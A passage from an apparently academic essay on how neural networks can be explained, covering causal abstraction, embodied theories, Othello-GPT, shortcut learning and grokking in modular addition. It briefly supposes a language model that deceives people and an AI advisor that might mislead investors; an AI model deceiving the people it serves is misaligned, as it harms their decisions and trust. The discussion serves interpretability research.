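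They then averaged the activity in five regions of the chip and tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. The test correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The averages also had rhythms much like a brain's, but in the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these closely followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them doesn't reveal much about how the chip processes information.

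Part of the trouble was the choice of behaviours to explain. The chip will run any game by following the instructions in its program, so most of the difference between *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* is in the instructions. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also started without a hypothesis. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They expect that the right structure would have been fairly easy to test once someone had thought of it.

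Their methods were deliberately naive, and only the lesions involved intervening on the chip, so the results are weak evidence against the more careful interventions that researchers now use on networks. The simulator supports Putnam's argument better than any of the analyses do. It is a complete causal model of the chip at the level of transistors. It can show what would happen if any transistor stuck, yet someone could run it for years without realising that the chip adds. Cummins similarly points out that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that mapping every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, was not enough to show how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

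### Levels and real parts

Mechanists can accept nearly all of this. An adder is part of the chip, and so is each transistor in the adder, so an account of either describes the same mechanism in more or less detail. He and colleagues take a similar view of Marr's three levels and argue that each level constrains the others. A system's purpose narrows down the algorithms worth looking for, and its hardware rules out those it couldn't run. They observe that most research on networks has been about the physical level, and the least has been about what the system is doing and why. If a language model deceives people, for instance, researchers might look for the circuit responsible before anyone has settled what counts as lying for such a model.

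But mechanists don't accept that a higher-level account can explain regardless of what the parts are doing. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a mapping requirement, which says that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or other features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in it. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well, but it fails this test because the planets don't move on circles upon circles, as they do in his model.

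Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply a later version of the requirement to the idea that language models explain how people use language. To meet it, a model must take the same kind of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and have internal processes that correspond, at a suitable level of abstraction, to those in the brain. They conclude that current models fall short but can still show how language could possibly be learned, which helps test claims that some innate ability is necessary.

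The carpenter's account of the peg easily meets the requirement, because the peg has a size and a shape. The requirement also rules out some functional analyses. Repeated addition gives the right answer to every multiplication, but it is a false account of the machine that uses the school method, because that machine never adds up twenty-four 13s. Cummins could agree, because he requires the system or its components to have the simpler capacities.

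It's harder to say what counts as a real part. A program may keep a variable in a different place in memory each time it runs, and a trained network may spread one quantity over all the units in a layer. If a part must be a fixed piece of hardware, the mapping requirement rules out good explanations that refer to such variables and quantities. If any pattern of activity can be a part, the requirement excludes very little, because Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task. So the requirement needs a restriction on maps just as much as causal abstraction does.

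Mechanists have a stronger case when they say that higher-level accounts have limits, because the lower level is the right one for explaining some things. As *Marr's Three Levels* describes, higher-level accounts treat each part in terms of its normal inputs and outputs, and ignore how it produces them. This makes them general, but they can't explain what happens when a part behaves abnormally. If a wooden peg swells by a sixteenth of an inch in damp weather and jams in the square hole, its size explains why it is stuck, but only facts about wood explain why it swelled. Similarly, the three-gate algorithm can't explain why the hand-built network goes wrong when one pair differs slightly and the other enormously, but the two weights of −0.99 can.

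### What causal abstraction can answer

Geiger and colleagues themselves cite Putnam, Cummins, and Jonas and Kording, but don't treat their arguments as an objection to causal abstraction. They agree that the best explanations of intelligent behaviour are usually at a higher level, and causal abstraction is meant to connect that level to the lower one.

This reply works well for the peg. A map could take the positions of the atoms to three variables: the peg's size, its shape, and whether it is rigid. Planing the peg intervenes on its size, and the higher-level model correctly predicts that a small enough peg will go through the round hole. Rearranging atoms without changing any of these variables doesn't affect whether the peg goes through. The carpenter's account is therefore a causal abstraction of the physicist's, and Putnam is contrasting two causal accounts of the same peg.

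The reply also suggests an experiment on the chip. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain group of transistors holds the number in the accumulator. While the chip is adding 3 to 5, the researcher replaces that group's state with the one it had in a run where the accumulator held 9. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 8 to 12. Jonas and Kording didn't try this kind of experiment, and they would have learned much more from it than from finding which transistors *Donkey Kong* needs to run.

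But a researcher has to think of the accumulator first, because interchange interventions and distributed alignment search both start from variables that someone has already proposed. Neither method would have led Jonas and Kording to look for registers and adders. Engineers know about these because people designed the chip around them, but a trained network has no such designer to consult.

Causal abstraction also doesn't settle which level to choose when several pass its test. Every network is a perfect abstraction of itself, with each unit as its own variable. Geiger and colleagues discuss a less extreme case, in which a network follows the three-gate algorithm except that it treats one pair of different inputs as the same. A more complicated algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly. They suggest that the simpler algorithm might explain more, partly because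 it lets us say that the network has mistaken the two inputs for each other. If so, a researcher who always preferred the account with higher interchange-intervention accuracy would choose the worse explanation. By Putnam's test of relevance, an explanation of most of the network's answers can leave the exception out, because it makes no difference to them, but an explanation of the one wrong answer has to include it.

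There may also be no convenient higher level to find. Jonas and Kording admit that if the brain isn't simple, guessing at models and testing them may never lead to the right one. Thompson likewise warns that a preference for theories that are easy to understand could lead scientists away from the truth. Part of a network's behaviour might come from a compact algorithm and the rest from thousands of special cases with little in common. The long and tedious account might be the only one for those special cases, and then Putnam's question of why anyone would look for terrible explanations when good ones are available would not apply.

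## Can behaviour be explained by the theory a system embodies?

According to the embodied-theory proposal, a chess program puts its rooks on open files, the columns with no pawns, because it contains a small theory of chess. Explaining its moves, on this view, means stating that theory. This explanation is short and covers a huge number of positions. It also accounts for some bad moves, such as putting a rook on an open file where it has nothing to attack. But the proposal works only if the theory is in the program, not just in the author's mind.

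### The theory in the programmers' minds

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that programmers have a theory of their program that cannot be put into text. He takes his notion of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, people who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must not only know that force equals mass times acceleration but also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise similar cases.

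Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it deals with, why each piece is as it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes. Naur's main example is a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and had its annotated text, full documentation and advice from the group that wrote it. In several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined the design, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The first group spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple solutions. Later programmers worked on the compiler without such advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

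Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results. A new team can't recover the theory from the documents alone. It can build its own theory, but that theory may differ from the original and conflict with the program text.

In the compiler case, good documents failed to convey a theory to one capable team, but this doesn't prove that no document could. Naur supports that stronger claim with an argument about similarity. To change a program well, a programmer must see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and Naur thought people can't reduce such resemblances to rules, just as they can't for faces or tunes. This argument is somewhat weaker now than in 1985, because trained networks recognise faces and tunes although nobody wrote down the criteria.

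The dead program also raises a difficulty for explaining behaviour by the programmers' theory. The chess program will still move its rooks to open files after its author has died. Her beliefs explain why she wrote the text, but whatever makes the program choose a move today must be in the text and the machine. If she typed a minus sign by mistake, so that the program avoids open files, her theory explains only what she meant to write. An explanation of the program's moves must use the claims that the text actually uses.

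Naur's view implies that a trained network is like a program that was dead from the start. Engineers may have a theory of the program that trains it, but nobody ever had a theory of what the trained weights do. Researchers who study the network are building a theory to fit an existing text, which Naur advised against. He recommended discarding the text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, but nobody knows how to write a language model's abilities by hand. So either there is no theory of the network until researchers build one, or the network contains a theory that no person put there.

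### Theories made of weights

The philosopher Paul Churchland believed that networks contain theories. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he proposed that a person's theory of the world consists of the strengths of the connections between brain cells, rather than sentences, and that a network's weights hold its theory in the same way. One of his examples was a network that had learned to tell the sonar echoes of undersea mines from those of rocks. Training had divided the possible activations of its hidden units into a region for mines and a region for rocks, each with a typical example, or prototype, near its centre. Churchland thought that understanding what something is means activating the right prototype. This would explain how people can understand a thing at a glance without being able to state any law about it.

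The weights serve one of the main functions of a theory, since they determine how the network classifies new echoes. But if the theory is the exact set of weights, even the slightest further training replaces it with another. Two networks that started from different random weights would almost never share a theory, even if they classified every echo the same way. Churchland saw this problem and considered identifying the theory with how the weights divide the activations, since different weights can produce the same division.

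That is an improvement, but it may leave too little to count as a theory. The sonar network contains nothing about metal, explosives or the sea. It could contain only the claims that one sort of echo comes from mines and another sort comes from rocks.

### Are the units theoretical terms?

Other critics doubted that networks were theories. They were mainly interested in networks that modelled the human mind, such as those that learned to read words aloud. In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued that psychologists should regard such networks as neither theories nor simulations of theories. A weather program simulates a theory because its programmers began with equations for the movement of air and wrote code to solve them. People who train a network to read may start with no comparable account of reading. McCloskey still thought networks could help psychologists develop theories.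 Researchers learn about human diseases from mice in a similar way, though the mice are not theories of disease.

In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green (1998) objected to the number of parts in connectionist networks. In a traditional theory, the unobserved things it proposes are fairly closely connected to the observations it accounts for. Astronomers proposed the planet Neptune because Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and a theory without Neptune gets that path wrong. A network has hundreds of units and connections, many of them optional. A network that reads well with 200 hidden units will probably read just as well with 190, so it's hard to see what claim about reading the other ten represent. Green also stressed that the units and connections correspond to nothing known to exist in the domain the network models. He concluded that networks could be serious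 theories of the mind only as literal models of the brain, built from what scientists know about neurons.

This argument assumes that the units and connections are the terms of the theory. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that the terms are more abstract properties of the network. His example is a model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people with brain damage make errors of both meaning and appearance, such as reading "apricot" as "peach" and "cat" as "cot". In 1993, David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied an earlier network's task, wiring and training, and the way they measured its errors. The damaged networks still made both kinds of error. The errors depended on attractors, which are patterns of activity that a network settles into. All the networks had learned an attractor for each familiar meaning.

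Optional details are therefore less of a problem than Green thought, because researchers can vary them to find out what the result depends on. The three-gate account of the hand-built network likewise leaves out most of the network's parts.

Goldsmith also draws on Mark Seidenberg's 1993 distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory systematically describes the data on a phenomenon and generates new predictions. An explanatory theory appeals to a small set of concepts that researchers have independent reason to accept. Seidenberg had helped to build a network that used a single process to read regular words such as "gave", exceptions such as "have" and invented words such as "mave", where the traditional account used two. He derived claims like this single-process account from general principles about networks, combined with conditions specific to reading.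 According to Goldsmith, Green was looking for a descriptive theory and so missed the explanatory one.

The general principles may contribute little to the explanation. Networks can learn a huge variety of patterns, and if the same principles would also have fitted the opposite findings about reading, most of the explanation comes from the conditions specific to reading.

Goldsmith's most important claim is that "theories are put forward by scientists, not by models". Models help researchers discover, test and present a theory, but don't embody it. The theory is in the article the researcher writes at the end. He and Naur both locate the theory in people rather than the system, although Naur denies that anyone could write it down.

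Goldsmith is right that explaining is something people do. But he and the critics were asking whether a network explains how people read, not why the network itself reads "have" as it does. A network might be useless as a theory of human reading and still contain information about English spelling that explains its own answers. Similarly, a road map doesn't put forward theories, but if it shows a bridge that a flood has washed away, the bridge on the map helps explain why a driver who followed it ended up at the edge of a river.

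### A board that nobody put there

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a network that does seem to contain something like the map. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip many discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It reliably chose legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

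Li and colleagues could read the state of each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that a black disc counted as white, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Its moves therefore depend on information about the board that nobody programmed into the network.

Simple probes did badly at finding that information when the researchers labelled discs as black or white, but they were almost perfectly accurate when Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone who describes a network's theory in the wrong terms may therefore wrongly conclude that the network has none.

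A board state is a set of facts about one game, whereas a theory of Othello would include the rule about trapping discs. Still, the decisive evidence in the experiment came from an intervention, the same kind of test researchers use for a causal translation. An embodied theory must pass this test to explain behaviour. Otherwise it has no effect on what the system does, like an old belief in the author's notes that never reached the chess program. Stating a theory that passes adds to a bare causal model because it specifies what the internal variables are about. Without that, we couldn't say that the network made an illegal move because it represented a disc as the wrong colour.

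### Implicit explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a much more general claim, that mechanistic interpretability is a principled way to understand networks because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis. The alternative is to treat a network as an oracle. If an AI system recommends buying a share, its past success is a reason to listen, but that record reveals nothing about the company. An investor would rather know what about the business led to the recommendation, especially if the system might be trying to mislead them.

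Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of such an explanation the network's "ur-explanation", an account of its behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at each layer, so giving the same outputs isn't enough.

One argument for the hypothesis concerns compression. A physicist can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions with a formula and a starting point because the pendulum moves regularly. A network that does well on new data must also have picked up regularities, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a good explanation should expose the structure that captures them. This is a good reason to expect some structure in a successful network, but that structure need not amount to a theory, since a network can exploit a regularity that has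 nothing to do with how its subject works.

Their other argument extends their defence of the reality of features. Networks make extraordinarily accurate predictions about new data, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded, even roughly, to the things and laws that produced the data. They conclude that the theories implicit in networks are a useful guide to the world. This goes further than explaining a network's outputs, because it offers a theory of the things the network makes predictions about.

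The philosopher Bas van Fraassen answered the original argument, about scientific theories, by saying that the surviving theories succeed because scientists discard the ones that fail. His reply fits networks even better, because training consists of changing whatever produces errors. It best explains success on data like the training data. Success in very different conditions, which some networks don't achieve, is harder to explain this way.

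*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes such a case. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on images held back from training. But they relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping this marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so details of the source predicted the diagnosis. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. Their earlier success was therefore partly explained by what they had learned about hospitals rather than lungs.

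### A false theory can explain

A theory can explain a system's behaviour without being true of the world. The claim that a certain marker indicates COVID-19 is medically absurd, but it helps explain why the network called a particular patient infected, and it predicts what will happen if someone swaps the marker. Similarly, if a planetarium program used Ptolemy's epicycles, an explanation of why it showed Mars in a certain place would have to include them. The modern theory of the solar system would explain the program's output less well, even though it describes Mars more accurately.

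Oh and Jin examine the opposite mistake, which is to take a good explanation of a network for an explanation of what the network predicts. Scientists often train a network on some phenomenon, work out what the network relies on, and present the result as a discovery about the phenomenon. The network is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and the account of it is faithful if it matches the network. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness wouldn't justify the claimed discovery, because testing for them doesn't involve examining how the phenomenon itself works.

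The argument is easiest to see with a phenomenon whose workings are known. Suppose a machine multiplies by the method taught in schools, and two networks predict its answers perfectly. One network uses the same method, and the other uses repeated addition. Suppose also that researchers have a completely faithful description of each network. Anyone who took the description of the second network as an account of the machine would be wrong. Anyone who took the description of the first as an account of the machine would be right only by luck, because they would have exactly the same evidence of reliability and faithfulness.

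More testing doesn't always show which property a network detects. Suppose that, in every hospital anyone can test, technicians position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects posture and a network that detects disease would then get the same test results. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing them on a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, but no such patient turns up, so they would have to create the case, for example by altering an image. To do that, they would already need to know what disease looks like in an X-ray.

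Oh and Jin allow that a network can suggest how a phenomenon might work, if independent theory or experiments support the suggestion. Human theories have a similar limitation, since rival theories can also fit the same data. But scientists usually expect a theory to fit with what they know from other fields, and training a network on a single set of data doesn't impose that requirement. Researchers could build in the right structure by allowing only networks that are consistent with known causes. The structure would then be a real feature of the phenomenon, but people would have supplied it rather than learned it from the network.

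### Several theories in one network

Beckmann and Queloz argue that large language models usually tackle a task with a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95. Together they produce the answer, 95. Each mechanism contains only part of a theory of addition, so it has been a simplification to speak of "the theory" that a network contains.

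Othello-GPT is also less systematic than the experiments on its board representation suggest. It has narrow rules, including one that updates certain squares only when someone plays on A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other units track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge. In the last few moves, the network seems to rely less on its board representation. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts require less computation by then.

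The partial theories a system embodies can also conflict. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends on their logical form, and researchers have found a circuit in language models that processes this form correctly. But other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, as if that determined validity, and they can override this circuit. As a result, the models are more likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are fruits than a valid argument that some apples are institutions.

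This makes it hard to explain an answer just by stating a theory. If a model accepts the argument about fruit, both mechanisms favour that answer, so the theory of logic may have contributed little. Neither theory specifies how strongly its own mechanism affects the output. Measuring that requires intervening on each mechanism, so an explanation by embodied theories needs a causal account to determine which theory's mechanism controls the output. The idea of a unique ur-explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend, is also less informative than it sounds, because such an explanation might be a long list of partial theories with a rule for combining them.

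Beckmann and Queloz conclude that finding a sound principle in a model isn't enough reason to trust it, because the model won't necessarily follow that principle. People use shortcuts too, but they can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases, whereas language models seem to lack central control. There is some evidence that researchers can at least separate a model's different mechanisms. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered only for a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting memorised text and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning largely survived.

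### Theories that people can't grasp

Even if researchers could find every partial theory in a network, people might be unable to understand some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network's computation depends on it but nobody could translate it into human terms. People can learn some unfamiliar concepts, though. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and showed examples to four top grandmasters, who then did better on similar positions. The result is encouraging, but grandmasters already share most of their chess concepts with AlphaZero.

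Under the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a suitable class of complexity. The weak form is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form, and leave it to others to define the class of complexity and prove or refute the principle.

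They do suggest by analogy that, just as any universal computer can imitate any other given enough time and memory, some intelligences can perhaps understand any other intelligence of the same class. But imitation is much easier than understanding. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand and still, like Putnam's physicist, miss the explanation of its behaviour.

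Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest that an understandable explanation should be fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. That condition is too weak, because if the length grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.9, an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would still have about 63 billion parts.

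Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that if the weak form is false, mechanistic interpretability can't succeed in explaining networks to people, and its researchers should consider doing something else. They also fear a world that depends on knowledge no human has. Even so, researchers could still predict some of a network's behaviour and control it by changing its activations, just as doctors could use aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. The network might behave as it does because of a theory it contains, but nobody could state that theory, and on the embodied-theory proposal, explaining the behaviour means stating the theory.

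## Does an explanation have to say why training produced the mechanism?

Researchers can state nearly everything that one small network does. It performs addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the procedure the network had learned, found the parts that carry it out, and showed what happens when those parts are removed. That is most of what a mechanist asks for. But their account describes the finished network, and training could have produced a different procedure.

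### Adding on a circle

Hours on a clock add modulo 12. A four-hour shift that starts at 11 ends at 3, because 11 plus 4 is 15, which is 3 more than 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 11 is at 330 degrees and 4 is at 120. The two angles add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 3 is at 90 degrees.

A network can do the same with ordinary numbers, because the cosine and sine of an angle together fix a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum of angles A and B:

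cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 4, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is 0.87. For 11, the cosine is 0.87 and the sine is −0.5. The first identity gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mark the point at 90 degrees, which is 3.

The network also has to score every possible answer and output the one with the highest score. The score for an answer at angle C is cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for answers further away. Here 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87, so the right answer leads by only 0.13.

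A second circle, with the numbers 150 degrees apart instead of 30, helps separate the right answer from the others. Counting from 0 up to 12 goes round this circle five times, so it has a frequency of 5, while the ordinary clock has a frequency of 1. The sum still comes out at 3, but different wrong answers now score close to it. Adding the scores from the two circles therefore puts the right answer well above the others.

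| Steps from the right answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer that uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

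Part of the evidence for this account comes from examining the weights. The last set of weights turns the activations of 512 hidden units into 113 scores. Nanda and colleagues found that it uses almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the identities accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the activations.

They also replaced 433 of the hidden units with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, which did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except those five reduced the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent. Without the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers an equal chance.

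### A sudden improvement, long prepared

This network soon answered all its training examples correctly but failed on new ones. Thousands of training steps later, it quite suddenly became good at those too. Researchers call this grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after leaving a training run going while on holiday.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. They divided the training into three phases, measured in epochs (passes through the training examples).

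In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, its loss stayed flat on both training and test pairs. But when the researchers removed the five frequencies from the scores, the training loss rose by more and more as this phase went on, which showed that the network was coming to rely on the circles even for sums it had already memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and only then did the network's performance on new pairs improve sharply.

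The phases overlap a little, because the circles kept improving during the clean-up. Still, it is an impressive discovery that the apparent leap was the end of a long, gradual change.

Nanda and colleagues could see this change only because they already knew which frequencies to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues therefore had to work out the mechanism before they could trace how it developed. The measures also did not let them predict when the improvement would come. When they trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights, all four finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times.

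### Clocks and pizzas

The same task did not always seem to produce the same mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some were standard transformers, which can use attention to multiply the cosines and sines together, as the trigonometric identities require. In others, the researchers held attention constant, so the network averaged its two inputs.

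Averaging the two positions also works. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees. The midpoint of 4 and 11 also lies at 45 degrees, but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 7 and 8 is directly opposite, at 225 degrees. All three pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and they call the method of adding angles the clock algorithm.

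The pizza method fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, 3 and 9 add up to 0 and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but some come close, and the scores for those pairs should be weak. The score for the right answer did depend on how far apart the inputs were in the networks with constant attention, but hardly did in the standard network. When the researchers removed all but one of the circles from a constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Accuracy was only 33 per cent with one circle but 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle needn't be on another.

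In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to unify the clock and the pizza by comparing both with the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. A prime such as 59 doesn't split into factors like this. But a hidden unit tuned to one frequency responds to a rough group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and a handful of these groups can overlap at just one number. McCracken and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out this method, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

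In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, and examined all the hidden units of one frequency together. In both networks, the numbers entering these units formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

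If they are right, the original account still holds for the circles and frequencies, but its claim that attention multiplies cosines and sines is in doubt. The shared disc doesn't by itself explain why the scores of the supposed clock depended so little on the distance between the inputs. So researchers still disagree about the middle of the procedure, even in what is probably the most thoroughly translated network.

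### What the finished mechanism can't explain

Settling that disagreement would still leave open why the network adds on circles, why it uses frequencies 14 and 35 rather than 15 and 36, and why it took so long to learn.

The task itself partly explains the circles, since addition modulo 113 wraps round. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) predicts from a task's symmetries how a network will arrange its inputs. The prediction isn't always obvious. Multiplication modulo 7, for example, also belongs on a circle. The powers of 3, modulo 7, run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then return to 1, so with the numbers in that order, multiplying means adding steps. Starting from 1, it takes two steps to reach 2 and three to reach 6, so 2 × 6 is five steps along, at 5. We can give this sort of explanation without knowing the weights or their history. But a table of memorised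 sums would also have fitted the training examples perfectly, and the network had one for a while, so the task doesn't explain why it ended up with something better.

The task can't explain why the network uses these particular frequencies. Any frequency works if it shares no factor with the modulus, and 113 is prime, so 56 frequencies would work equally well (the rest are mirror images). The four extra networks used different ones, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one and 2, 9, 19 and 31 in another. Only the random starting weights differed between the networks, so an explanation of the frequencies must start with those weights.

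In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how the explanation might continue, using a simpler network with no attention and a modulus of 23. Each unit's random starting weights are a mixture of waves of every frequency. Each frequency has one wave in the unit's incoming weights and another in its outgoing weights. Training makes all the frequencies grow, but a frequency grows faster if it is already large and its two waves match well. Small initial differences therefore grow until one frequency dominates the unit. He, Wang and colleagues call this a lottery and prove that it happens in a simplified version of the network whose starting weights are very small.

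This explains why each unit settles on a frequency, and which one. It doesn't explain why the larger transformer used only 5 of its 56 frequencies, since the 512 units in the simpler network together covered all 11 of theirs. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use a few frequencies instead of all of them when they have an extra layer or can learn their own codes for the inputs, but they say they don't know why.

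One account explains the delay as a competition between two solutions. Memorising needs more weight with every example, whereas the circles need about the same however many examples there are, so with enough data, weight decay eventually favours the circles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to predict two effects that they then observed. Few explanations in this field have passed a test like that. In the first effect, a network that has grokked loses its ability to handle new examples if it is trained further on too little data. In the second, a network given a borderline amount of data improves late but only partly.

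The details of the delay differ between networks. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights were shrinking sharply when performance on new pairs began to improve rapidly. In the network that He and colleagues studied, the weights were still growing at that point. Training was still reducing the loss while weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies, and weight decay became the dominant influence only later, at around step 10,000.

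### What sets a system off and what shaped it

The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes, the events that come before an effect and set it off, from structuring causes, which make the trigger have that effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because of how somebody wired it years ago, not because of the cold.

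The two examples differ in that the programming is in the computer now, whereas the person who wired the thermostat may be dead. A causal translation of a network is like a description of the programming. It explains much more than the trigger does, because it shows why an input of 4 and 11 leads to 15, but it leaves out whatever put the programming there. When a chatbot calls a bug a goblin, the user's question is the trigger, the weights are the programming, and the rewards for metaphors about creatures correspond to the person who did the wiring.

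Dretske drew the distinction to argue that people's beliefs explain what they do even if neuroscience can explain every movement of their bodies. In his view, an animal's internal state may indicate, for example, that food is near. If learning gives that state control over a movement because it indicates this, the state becomes a belief that food is near. The belief then explains why the animal's nerves came to work as they do, while the nerves explain how the movement happens.

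If an activation carries useful information about the input, training strengthens its influence on the output because doing so reduces the loss. This might suggest that any explanation of what a network does has to include its history.

Ludwig raises two objections to Dretske's account. First, suppose someone who came into existence five minutes ago, complete with memories, opens the window. We explain this by saying that she wanted fresh air, and the explanation seems perfectly good, though she never learned anything. Second, on Dretske's account, a state acquires its content only once it has gained control of the movement, so the content comes too late to explain how the state gained control. The information the state carried earlier explains that.

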